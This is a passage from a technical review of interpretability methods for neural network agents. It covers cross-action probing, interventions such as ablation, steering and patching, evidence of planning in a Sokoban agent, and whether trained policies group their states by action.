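| far (0) | turning (1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| near (1) | turning (1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

In both networks, anyone who knows *s* can work out *a* from the hidden state, so I(H; A | S) is 1 bit. But the networks encode the door differently. Suppose we train a probe to tell near from far using only recordings of driving. In the (*s*, *a*) network, the probe learns to use the first number. The second number never varies during training, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights gives it no weight. The probe is then 100% correct on recordings of turning. In the XOR network, the probe learns to label 1 as near, but 1 means far when the robot turns, so the probe's accuracy on recordings of turning is 0%.

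A single probe trained on driving and turning together also fails in the XOR network. A hidden state of 1 is equally likely to mean a near door or a far one, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can do better than 50%. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that the network contains no information about the door, even though the hidden state and the action together determine exactly whether the door is near or far.

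*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) tests whether a classifier trained on the neural activity for one thing's position on a screen also works for another's, and reports a case of this reversal, in which the decoding axis was inverted. It also notes that a decoder trained on one code can fail on another even if a linear transformation turns one code into the other.

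Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, use conditional mutual information for a different purpose. Their measure *R* is the information about the world that the agent holds internally beyond what its sensors currently provide. If *W* is the state of the world and *O* is the sensor reading, then

R = I(W; H | O)

They conditioned on the sensors to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose internal state matches the world only because it copies its input. A feedforward network has an *R* of zero, since its hidden state is a function of its sensor reading.

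Marstaller and colleagues evolved simulated agents to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agents had only four sensors, with a gap in the middle, so they often had to combine readings from different moments to tell small blocks from large ones. Agents with a higher *R* tended to perform better when their networks were built from logic gates (a correlation of 0.55), but the correlation was not significant for agents with ordinary neural networks.

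*R* does not measure action-dependence. A robot that remembers a door behind it has a positive *R* even if its code for the door never changes. *R* can also be 0 for an action-dependent code. If the door is out of view and the sensors provide no information about it, *R* for the door is 0 in the XOR network, but 1 bit in the (*s*, *a*) network.

### From information to probes

Marstaller and colleagues calculated *R* by counting how often each combination of states occurred. This worked because they reduced the world to four yes-or-no facts and treated each of the network's ten hidden units and two output units as on or off, which allows 4,096 internal patterns. Counting does not work for a hidden state of several hundred decimal numbers. With any noise in the system, no hidden state occurs twice, so each one identifies a single recording and therefore the action in it. Counting would then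 put I(H; A | S) at its maximum even if the action had no effect.

A probe avoids this by looking only for patterns that hold across many recordings. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes what a probe measures as usable information, the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. The paper contrasts this with mutual information, which is the same between a document and its topic whether or not the document is encrypted. The choice of family is therefore a hypothesis about how the network encodes the fact being probed.

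Cross-action decoding takes these steps:

1. Divide the recordings into a training set and a test set, keeping all the recordings of any one door in the same set.
2. Train a probe to tell near from far, using only the recordings of driving in the training set.
3. Test it on the recordings of driving in the test set. This gives the within-action accuracy.
4. Test the same probe, without retraining, on the recordings of turning in the test set. This gives the cross-action accuracy.
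5. Repeat with driving and turning swapped, and average the results.

The first step matters because a probe can learn particular images. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that a linear decoder has enough parameters to do this, so a decoder for cats and dogs needs to be tested on cats and dogs that weren't in its training data. Likewise, a probe for doors needs to be tested on new doors. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) uses a similar procedure for neural recordings, but it holds out 10% of the trials in the first condition and tests on all the trials in the second. With matched states this would be a mistake, because the recordings of turning contain the same images that the probe was trained on.

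With more than two actions, we can train a probe on all but one and test it on the one left out. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a version of this with eight conditions, four on each side of a distinction. It trains on three from each side and tests on the remaining two, in all 16 possible ways. For a robot with four actions and two distances, only four of the 16 tests leave out the same action at both distances. In the other 12, the training data include both test actions, each paired with the opposite distance.

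To compare results from different layers or networks, we can express the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy above chance:

loss = (within-action accuracy − cross-action accuracy) / (within-action accuracy − chance)

The loss is 0 if the probe works equally well in both contexts and 1 if it falls to chance. In the XOR network the loss is 2, because the probe falls as far below chance as it was above.

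### A shifted code or a different one

A probe can also fail in a new action context only because the action shifts all the network's values by the same amount. Suppose that during driving the network represents a near door as +1 and a far one as −1, and that turning adds 3 to both. A probe trained during driving to classify anything above 0 as "near" now classifies every door as near and scores 50%. The difference between near and far hasn't changed, so subtracting each action context's average first makes the probe 100% correct again.

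*Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) separates these cases by testing two decoders, one of which first shifts the new data so that their average matches that of the training data. Any remaining error comes from a change in the shape of the code. Reporting accuracy both with and without this correction is worthwhile. Both contexts need the same mix of distances, because if the robot was near the door more often when it turned, the correction would remove part of the signal.

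A direct way to compare the two codes is to find the direction in which each one changes with distance. Let *u* be the average hidden state for near doors minus the average for far doors, calculated separately for driving and turning. The cosine of the angle between them is

α = (u_drive · u_turn) / ( |u_drive| |u_turn| )

The two directions are the same if α is 1, at right angles if it is 0, and opposite if it is −1. α is 1 for the (*s*, *a*) network and −1 for the XOR network. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) calls α the abstraction score and shows that, under mild assumptions, it predicts how well a linear probe transfers between contexts after each has been centred.

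### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis needs no probe. It starts from a table showing how similar the network's responses are for every pair of situations. Halvagal and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state and then used the cosine as their measure of similarity:

similarity(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / ( |hᵢ| |hⱼ| )

They averaged this similarity over pairs of maze positions that shared a best action, then compared the result with the average over all pairs and with the result from the same network before training. Because the table contains only similarities, researchers can compare networks of different sizes. The method is therefore well suited to testing whether a network groups inputs by their best action, provided researchers check how much the groupings they want to compare overlap.

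It is less suitable for testing whether the code for a door changes with the action, because a strong but separate code for the action can dominate the similarities. Suppose near and far are coded as +1 and −1, and driving and turning as +3 and −3. A near door then gives (1, 3) during driving and (1, −3) during turning. The cosine similarity between these is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which looks like an almost complete reversal. But the first number, which codes the door's distance, is the same during both actions, so a probe that reads only that number can always tell near from far.

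### Raw input, untrained networks and shuffled labels

Consider an invented case. A physical robot's recordings match only approximately, because turning slightly blurs the image. Researchers train linear probes to tell near doors from far ones, using either a middle layer of the network or the raw pixels:

| Probe reads | Within-action accuracy | Cross-action accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 92% | 61% | 31/42 = 0.74 |
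| Raw pixels | 80% | 74% | 6/30 = 0.20 |

Chance is 50%. If the matches were exact, the loss for pixels would be zero apart from sampling error, so 0.20 measures how much the input changed. The loss for the hidden state is much larger, so the researchers may conclude that this layer's code for distance, as measured by a linear probe, differs between driving and turning by more than the images do.

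They can't yet conclude that the action caused the difference, because the network could have amplified the blur. They could test this by feeding in the same sharp images with different action contexts. If the loss stays near 0.74, blur doesn't explain the difference. They also can't conclude that the code has changed direction until they correct for a shift, and they can't rule out a stable code in another layer. To find out whether the robot uses this code at all, they would have to change the hidden state and watch what the robot does.

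Raw input is also a useful check on what the network adds. Jiang and colleagues found that probes could identify the instructed object almost perfectly from the network's instruction tokens. But the instruction names the object, so a probe on the words alone should manage this too. Hewitt and colleagues propose training one probe on the baseline *B* together with the hidden state, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state:

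performance([B; H]) − performance([B; 0])

The difference measures what the hidden state contributes beyond the baseline. Subtracting the baseline can change the conclusion. In the language model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information that the word alone could not supply persisted much deeper into the network.

An untrained network with the same design is another essential comparison. Its random weights still mix the action with the image, so it may show some loss without having learned anything. Marstaller and colleagues measured *R* in 100,000 random networks of each type before turning to evolved ones. For a large robot model, a few dozen random versions would give a rough range.

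To check how much their probe could memorise, Sheta and colleagues trained a second probe on randomly shuffled answers and tested whether the real probe did significantly better. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the eight models they tested, the real probe had only a small advantage. To test for action-dependence, we can instead randomly swap the action labels "driving" and "turning" within each matched pair, recalculate the loss, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real loss is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the action context probably matters.

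These checks matter more when the probe is more flexible. Sheta and colleagues' probe had a layer of 512 units, which lets it combine numbers in ways that a linear probe can't. Suppose that a network stores both *a* and *s* XOR *a*. If we train a probe on driving and turning together, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, but a flexible one can get all four by computing the XOR. Its success would hide the reversal in the code for the door. So it makes sense to start with a linear probe and report whether a more flexible one changes the result. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, nonlinear probes improved R² by only about 0.03 at most when predicting how the actions would move the mugs.

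### How many recordings are enough

Successive recordings from one episode are often nearly identical, so the confidence interval should be based on the number of independent episodes. Suppose the 61% cross-action accuracy in our example comes from 50 episodes with 40 recordings each. If all 2,000 recordings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 63%. If the recordings within each episode were practically copies, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 47% to 75%, making the accuracy indistinguishable from chance.

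*MotionMEM* (2026), which probes a robot policy, divides the data into five groups of whole episodes and tests each group with a probe trained on the other four. It scales and compresses the hidden states using only the training episodes, so that no information leaks from the test episodes into the probe. It also weights every episode equally so that long ones do not dominate.

To get a confidence interval for the loss, we can draw whole episodes at random with replacement, sampling the training set and the test set separately, then retrain the probe and recalculate the loss. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval is especially important when the within-action accuracy is low. For example, accuracies of 53% and 51% give a loss of 0.67, almost as high as in our example, even though they differ by only two percentage points.

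Testing many layers also risks false positives. Testing 32 layers at ten moments after each action gives 320 results, and about 16 of them would pass a 5% significance test even if actions had no effect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer and moment on one set of episodes and reporting the loss on another.

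## How can one show that the agent uses what the measurement finds?

Even if our robot's code for the door differs between driving and turning, the difference doesn't affect its behaviour unless later layers use that code. Recordings alone can't show whether later layers use it, so researchers have to intervene.

### Why readable information may be idle

A network trained to produce useful outputs may still hold information that doesn't help produce them. A probe can also recover a fact only because that fact correlates with something the network needs. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites experiments in which probes recovered linguistic properties that a model's task did not require.

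Agents can also fail to use information that would help them. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate 5 × 5 grids, seeing only the adjacent squares and remembering earlier ones. A linear probe was used to predict the most direct move to the goal from the model's hidden state. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right and the model's own choice was wrong in 58.3% of states. The probe was wrong and the model was right in less than 2% of states for every model.

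A change may reach the layers that compute actions without altering the agent's choice. Jiang and colleagues applied the final action readout to intermediate layers of their robot models. Naming a different object in the instruction shifted these intermediate predictions, but the robots still usually went for the original object.

### Four ways to intervene

Suppose our robot brakes when a door is near, whether it has just driven forward or turned. Researchers can test whether it relies on the same internal representation of "near" in both cases.

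One way is to remove the code. They train a probe on recordings made after driving, which gives a direction *w* of length 1, and replace each hidden state *h* with

h′ = h − ((h − m) · w) w

where *m* is the average hidden state. Every state now has the same value along *w*, so this probe can no longer tell near from far. If the robot brakes badly after driving but normally after turning, it uses a code that depends on the action. If its braking gets equally worse in both cases, the code is shared. If its braking doesn't change, either the robot doesn't use this code or it has a second copy elsewhere.

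Removing almost any information might harm a network, so *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a control that removes the same amount of information, chosen at random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that imperfect removal also confounds the result. If some of the distance information survives, the robot may seem not to need it. If other information is removed too, the robot may brake badly for an unrelated reason.

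Researchers can also write the code into the hidden state:

h′ = h + αw

Here α sets the strength of the edit. An edit that encodes "near" when the door is far should make the robot brake too early. If the direction learned after driving also causes early braking after turning, the code is shared across the two actions, whereas an effect only after driving means the code depends on the action. As a control, researchers should repeat the edit with several random directions of the same length.

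An agent may use the information a probe finds even if changing the hidden state along the probe's direction has no effect, because later layers may use a different direction. Luo and colleagues found that adding their probe's direction, scaled to produce the intended change in the probe's reading, hardly affected the models' choices. They then measured how the hidden state shifts when the model sees a square marked as blocked instead of free, and learned which shifts go with which changes in the value of each move. Adding these shifts influenced the models more consistently, especially in later layers, while random directions of the same size and shifts learned from shuffled data did not. When they used the probe to pick a move and the learned shift to push the model towards it, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 30 of 100 test grids, up from 14.

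A third method is to copy part of the hidden state from one run into another. This tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas removal tests whether the robot needs it. Researchers copy only the part that codes the door's distance, because copying the whole hidden state can't isolate the code for one fact. Wijmans and colleagues copied the whole state when they transplanted a blind agent's memory into a second agent.

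Suppose they take this part from a run where the robot has just driven forward and the door is near. If they copy it into a run where the robot has also just driven forward but the door is far, the robot should brake. If the code is shared, the robot should also brake when they copy the part into a run where it has just turned and the door is far. In the XOR network, this second copy changes nothing, because the copied value is 1 and the network already codes a far door after a turn as 1. As controls, they can copy the part between two runs with the same distance and action, which should have no effect, and copy a random part of equal size, which shows how much any disturbance matters.

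Finally, researchers can keep the image and the stored memory the same and change the action input from "drive forward" to "turn left". If the robot brakes differently, the action input might have changed the robot's code for the door's distance, or a later layer might have used the input directly. Researchers can test this by copying back only the distance code from the original run. If braking returns to normal, the action input acted through that code; otherwise, it acted some other way. As a control, they can copy back a random part of equal size. If changing the action input never affects braking, any change it makes to the distance code doesn't affect braking either.

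### States the network never produces

All these methods can create hidden states that never occur in normal operation, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it usually works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

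They also construct a small network in which such a state gives a misleading result. The network adds up the outputs of three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive, and to class B otherwise. To turn B into A, the researchers add the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
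| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the edit, the network assigns both B inputs to A. But for the first B input, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which never responds to a natural input, so this change doesn't show that the network normally uses the edited direction.

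An edit that creates an unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about that state. But Grant and colleagues show that an edit that seems harmless in one context can change the output in another. Researchers should therefore report how far the edited states are from natural ones, check whether they activate units that are normally silent, and repeat the test in varied situations. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit to a recurrent model should produce the intended sequence of later states as well as change the immediate reading.

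### Rewriting a Sokoban agent's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and interventions together to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in planner or an explicit model of the game, and solved 97.3% of new levels. Its network has three recurrent layers. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square and goes through three updates, called "ticks", before each move.

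They guessed that the agent would plan square by square. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would step there again before the end of the episode and, if so, from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Since the usual answer is "never", the researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The ranges cover the three layers:

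| Probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation of the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hidden state at the square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Raw observation of 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Hidden state at 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

Including the neighbouring squares improves the hidden-state probes only slightly, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square's own position. But the raw observation is a weak baseline, because a probe on it receives only one square or a small patch, while the network has already combined information from across the board. An untrained network of the same design would be a stricter baseline.

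To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 ticks while the board stayed the same. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over these ticks. In individual levels, the decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box. A few ticks later, the probes showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. The agent also needed more waiting time when it had to look further ahead. In levels where an obvious first push would block a corridor, it solved at least half without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to solve at least half when the corridor was fourteen squares long.

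The next test was to rewrite the plan. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short option. They added the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way:

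| Layer | Agent's path, probe | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits, which were about the same size as the real ones, worked surprisingly often on the agent's path, perhaps because any disturbance on the short path can put the agent off it. Their success varied so widely that a single random direction would have been a poor control. At layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one of them succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Edits that were too weak or too strong succeeded less often.

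Another experiment is harder to explain as mere disturbance. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target would block the corridor, and without waiting time the agent solved none of these levels. The researchers then edited the agent's internal representation of the entrance square to encode that the agent would step through it. Editing layer 2 this way often led the agent to push the first box aside and solve the level.

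This result also helps distinguish a plan from a prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies language models, counts a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word and to prepare for it. The Sokoban agent likewise prepared for the step that the researchers had written in, by moving the box out of the way.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that changing the decoded box directions changed where the boxes went, but found no mechanism for comparing plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found one by examining the weights of an agent with the same design. Each of the agent's layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. Channels for competing box directions suppress each other until only the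 strongest remains active.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared probes with direct edits to the channels, measuring how often each could make the agent take a different action. For box movements, direct edits succeeded 86.3% of the time and the probe 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, direct edits succeeded 53.2% of the time and the probe 20.7%. They attribute the probes' lower scores to channels that correlate with the plan without contributing to it. The 53.2% figure includes moves where the agent was pushing a box, when the channels for its own movements don't affect its action.

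### Choosing the concept in advance

Bush and colleagues could interpret the probes' predictions as plans partly because they chose a suitable concept. They also tested whether the Sokoban agent stored a list of its next moves, by training probes on a layer's entire hidden state to predict its action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square ones, but predicted only slightly better than probes trained on the raw observation. Someone who tested only this concept might have concluded that the agent did not plan.

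The square-by-square concept did not transfer well to Mini PacMan, a game in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained an agent with the same design on this game and found little evidence that it represented whether, and from which direction, it would next step onto each square. After some experimentation, they had more success with a version of the concept that covered only the next 16 steps. Probes could predict whether the agent would visit a square from the hidden state at that square alone, but they predicted the direction well only when they were also given the neighbouring squares. The agent may store only the visits at each square, or it may spread the direction across several squares.

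The original concept probably suits Sokoban better because a level ends once the boxes are on their targets. In Mini PacMan, the same maze fills with food again, so the agent's next visit to a square may be far in the future and depend on where the ghosts go. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent plans towards a particular pill or ghost, however far away it is, and that even the 16-step concept only correlates with its actual plan.

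A failed probe therefore counts against the concept it tested, not against planning in general. But researchers who keep trying concepts until one works risk finding a chance correlation. They should confirm the chosen concept on new episodes and then test it with an intervention. The Mini PacMan results include only probes, so they don't show whether the agent uses what the probes found.

### Percept, plan or both?

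While the Sokoban agent waits, a floor square looks the same at every tick, but the hidden state at its position changes as the plan develops. The hidden state therefore depends on the planned action. This alone doesn't make the agent's perception of the square action-dependent, because the network could store "floor" and "enter from the left" side by side, like the network that stored *s* and *a* separately.

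The network's channels provide some evidence that it stores plans and percepts separately. Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying plans and eight as mainly showing where the targets, boxes and agent are. Erasing the memory of the plan channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%. But this doesn't show that percepts matter less, because the network recomputed the erased channels from the current observation. It could recover a box's location this way, but not a plan built up over several steps.

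Cross-action decoding could test whether the plan changes how the agent encodes what it perceives. Researchers could run the same level twice and, in the second run, edit the plan at one square so that the agent planned a different route. They would then record activations at unedited squares along both routes and train a probe to tell targets from empty floor, using only squares that the agent planned to enter. If the probe worked equally well on squares that the agent planned to avoid, the agent would be representing the plan alongside an unchanged percept. If the probe failed on those squares even after a correction for a uniform shift in the activations, the plan would have changed how the agent encodes the percept.

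To test whether the agent uses this code, the researchers could copy the code for "target" from a target square into an empty floor square and see whether the agent tries to push a box there. If this worked regardless of the agent's plans for the two squares, the agent would be using a shared code. If it worked only when the agent had the same plan for both squares, the percept that guides the agent would depend on the plan.

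Sokoban may be too easy a test, because the agent sees the whole board at every step and has little need to remember it. If the agent saw only nearby squares, it would have to remember both what distant squares contain and what it plans to do there.

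## Do trained agents group what they see by the action it calls for?

Some trained networks represent different scenes similarly when the scenes call for the same action. Our robot, for example, might represent an open door and an empty stretch of corridor in nearly the same way. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm, the task and the layer of the network.

### One maze, two learning algorithms

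Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN and PPO on a copy of a maze that neuroscientists had used with mice. Reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. The networks received an image of the maze from above and earned a reward only at the goal. Each had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units. Both learned to solve the maze, but DQN's network grouped positions by the maze's symmetry, while PPO's grouped them by best action.

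The two groupings overlap, so one could be a by-product of the other. Only 2.4% of all pairs of positions are symmetric, while 30% share a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric. Suppose a network gave every pair in its own grouping a similarity of 1 and every other pair a similarity of 0. The averages would then be:

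| Network groups only by | Symmetric pairs | Pairs sharing a best action | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| symmetry | 1 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| best action | 0.62 | 1 | 0.30 |

Grouping by action can't explain DQN's result, because it would make the action-sharing pairs the most similar. PPO's result can't come from grouping by symmetry, which would barely raise the similarity of action-sharing pairs above the average. But grouping by action doesn't fully explain PPO's result either, because it should also make symmetric pairs more similar than average, and they stayed close to the average. Perhaps the 38% of symmetric pairs that call for different actions had especially dissimilar codes.

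DQN and PPO also differ in that DQN keeps learning from stored experience, whereas PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third algorithm, SARSA, which learns the value of actions, like DQN, but from its current policy's experience, like PPO. On a smaller maze, SARSA's network grouped positions by symmetry, as DQN's did, so the source of the data is unlikely to explain the contrast between DQN and PPO. The DQN and SARSA networks also had moderately more similar representations for positions that shared a best action, so they differ from PPO in degree.

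The maze can't show whether DQN's network responds to symmetry itself, because symmetric positions also have the same value. A network that only learned to predict reward would group them the same way.

Another experiment supports the idea that the learning objective matters. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and the two often share most of their layers. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave each its own network and trained them on Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The separate actor specialised in actions and kept little information about how one situation leads to another. Its hidden states before and after a step contained 23% more information about the action taken than a shared network's did,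 while the critic's contained 48% less. The information that one hidden state gave about the next was 96% lower in the actor than in the shared network, and more than four times as high in the critic.

The groupings in the maze formed early in training, before performance peaked, so they do not depend on the agent having mastered the maze. In both DQN and PPO, the hidden states for all positions first became more alike, and then mainly the pairs in each algorithm's characteristic grouping stayed alike.

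### Other games and a language model

The contrast was less clear in other tasks. In Cartpole, an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Halvagal and colleagues sampled 500 states and their mirror images. Both DQN and PPO represented states that led to the same push similarly, and states that led to opposite pushes as opposites. Learning values, as DQN does, therefore doesn't prevent a network from grouping states by action. Only DQN also represented a state and its mirror image as more alike than a random pair of states.

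In Pong, DQN's network represented mirror images slightly more similarly, but not states that led to the same action. PPO's network grouped states by action, but only in its later layers and most strongly in the part that outputs the action. That part has to reflect the chosen action, so the result is weak evidence of how the network represents the ball and paddles.

Halvagal and colleagues suggest that grouping by symmetry helps agents learn related tasks. They trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another game. Compared with agents that had no earlier training, DQN scored higher in five of the six pairings, once by only 0.01 points, and PPO scored lower in five. Most differences were small relative to the spread in scores, and each result came from only three runs. DQN's largest change was a drop in its Pong score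 from 11.8 to 5.9 after training on Space Invaders, perhaps because the mirror symmetry of the two games runs in different directions. DQN and PPO also differ in many ways besides grouping by symmetry. A better test would be to train PPO to group by symmetry and see whether its transfer improves, which Halvagal and colleagues leave for future work.

They also asked the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to navigate a maze of 15 places described in text. The model's hidden states were similar for places that shared a best action in all six prompt formats they tried. Its hidden states were more alike for symmetric places than for other places at the same depth in the maze only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree or, to a lesser extent, listed its connections in order. Shuffling the list removed the effect. The same network can therefore group a task's states differently depending on how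 the task is presented.

### Clusters in policies trained by imitation

Many robots learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. One such method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to reproduce an expert's actions. In *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) looked for a pattern called neural collapse in the visual features of networks trained this way. These features are the numbers that the image-processing part of the network passes to the part that computes actions.

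Researchers first described neural collapse in image classifiers in 2020. If training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training images, the last-layer features of all images in a class converge on one point. The points for different classes also become equally far from the overall average and separated from one another by equal angles.

Qi and colleagues used three measures of this. The first compares the spread within two classes, *c* and *d*, with the distance between them:

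CDNV = (σ_c² + σ_d²) / (2 |μ_c − μ_d|²)

Here μ is a class's average feature vector and σ² is its variance around that average. If both variances are 1 and the averages are 10 apart, CDNV is 2/200, or 0.01. The second measure is how much the class averages vary in their distance from the overall average, relative to the mean distance. The third is how much the cosines of the angles between class averages vary. All three measures are zero when collapse is complete. With four classes, every cosine is then −1/3.

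The simplest test was Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft can fire one of three engines or do nothing. Qi and colleagues trained a network to imitate an expert and grouped the training images by the expert's action. With this grouping, all three measures approached zero as the network learned.

Continuous actions have no ready-made classes. One task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and another was to stack one block on another. For the pushing task, Qi and colleagues first sorted the expert's actions into five classes with a standard clustering algorithm. CDNV rose during training, so the visual features were not clustering by the raw actions.

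They then sorted images from both tasks into eight classes by the target's position and rotation relative to the block, such as "left, below and clockwise". All three measures now fell during training. The measures also fell when images were sorted by how the expert's next actions moved the block, but in the pushing task these clusters were looser.

This is weaker evidence of grouping by action than the Lunar Lander result. The target's position relative to the block is a fact about the scene. It determines where the block has to go, but the right movement also depends on where the pusher is. If the pusher is on the wrong side of the block, it has to go around first. The visual features may therefore describe the scene in terms that suit the task, with later layers computing the action.

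### Does training for clusters help?

Qi and colleagues also used the three measures as a training target. With only 100 demonstrations of the pushing task, they first trained the policy's image-processing part to form clusters by relative position and rotation, then trained the whole policy as usual. The block's final coverage of the target rose from 42% to 72% for an O-shaped block and from 39% to 50% for a B-shaped one. On a real robot arm, successes rose from five to eight in ten trials, and in a cluttered scene with 200 demonstrations, from six to nine in ten. Ten trials are too few to be confident about either difference.

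The pretraining used the block's true position and rotation, which ordinary training did not use. The extra information might have helped even without the clusters.

A later experiment separated these explanations, but in navigation. Son, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, trained robots to reach the place shown in a goal image. They sorted training images by the direction of the goal, from far left to far right, with an extra class for goals out of view. They then compared several kinds of pretraining on simulated routes with difficult intersections:

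| Pretraining | Success, indoors | Success, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 48% |
| Equally separated clusters, as in Qi and colleagues | 12% | 40% |
| Clusters in order from left to right | 91% | 74% |

Equally separated clusters did not help, probably because neighbouring directions call for more similar steering than opposite ones do. Pretraining the network only to classify the goal's direction reduced outdoor success to 16%, so the labels alone don't explain the benefit of ordered clusters. Without any pretraining, ordinary imitation still taught the network a graded version of grouping by action, with the directions roughly in order but the classes overlapping heavily.

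Other results also suggest that tight clusters are not universal. In *Imitate Optimal Policy*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained by reward. They used a small grid designed so that each action was best equally often and the agent visited all states equally often. There, last-layer features for states with the same best action collapsed toward a single point. The features also collapsed in a car-racing game but not in Breakout or Pong, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the lack of collapse to incomplete exploration and uneven experience. This is compatible with PPO's grouping by action in Pong, because features can be more alike than average without converging on one point.

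In *CLASS* (2025), a network was trained by imitation on a robot manipulation task with varying camera viewpoints. An image's nearest neighbours in the network's features mostly came from similar viewpoints. After pretraining that brought together images with matching future actions, images from different viewpoints clustered together. These visualisations don't show how strong the grouping was, but they suggest that a policy can learn to imitate actions while viewpoint still dominates its visual features.

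### How much the output layer explains

Some grouping by action follows from how a network produces its output. Suppose a driving network computes its speed and steering angle, *y*, from its last-layer features *h*:

y = Wh + b

The matrix *W* has only two rows, one for speed and one for steering. If *h* has 512 numbers, most changes to it have no effect on *y*. For any change *z* with Wz = 0,

W(h + z) + b = Wh + b

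Including *z* therefore does not make the network more accurate. Training usually also includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so discourages the use of weights to produce *z*. The resulting representation mostly encodes the action.

In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied networks that imitated simulated robots and human drivers. The networks' last-layer features collapsed to as many dimensions as the action had, but not when the researchers removed weight decay. The same collapse occurred in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, so it is not specific to agents or actions.

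Ignoring the last layer isn't enough to avoid this problem. Rangamani and Unal (2026) found in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* that several layers before the output also contained little except the target action, both in eight-layer networks that imitated simulated robots and in a driving network. Researchers therefore need to measure grouping at every layer and report how far before the output it begins.

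The Lunar Lander result is more informative on this point. Its visual features passed through another six-layer network before the output, so a single linear output layer can't explain why they clustered by action. In Halvagal and colleagues' maze, by contrast, the groupings were clearest in the two fully connected layers just before the output layers.

### What survives inside a cluster

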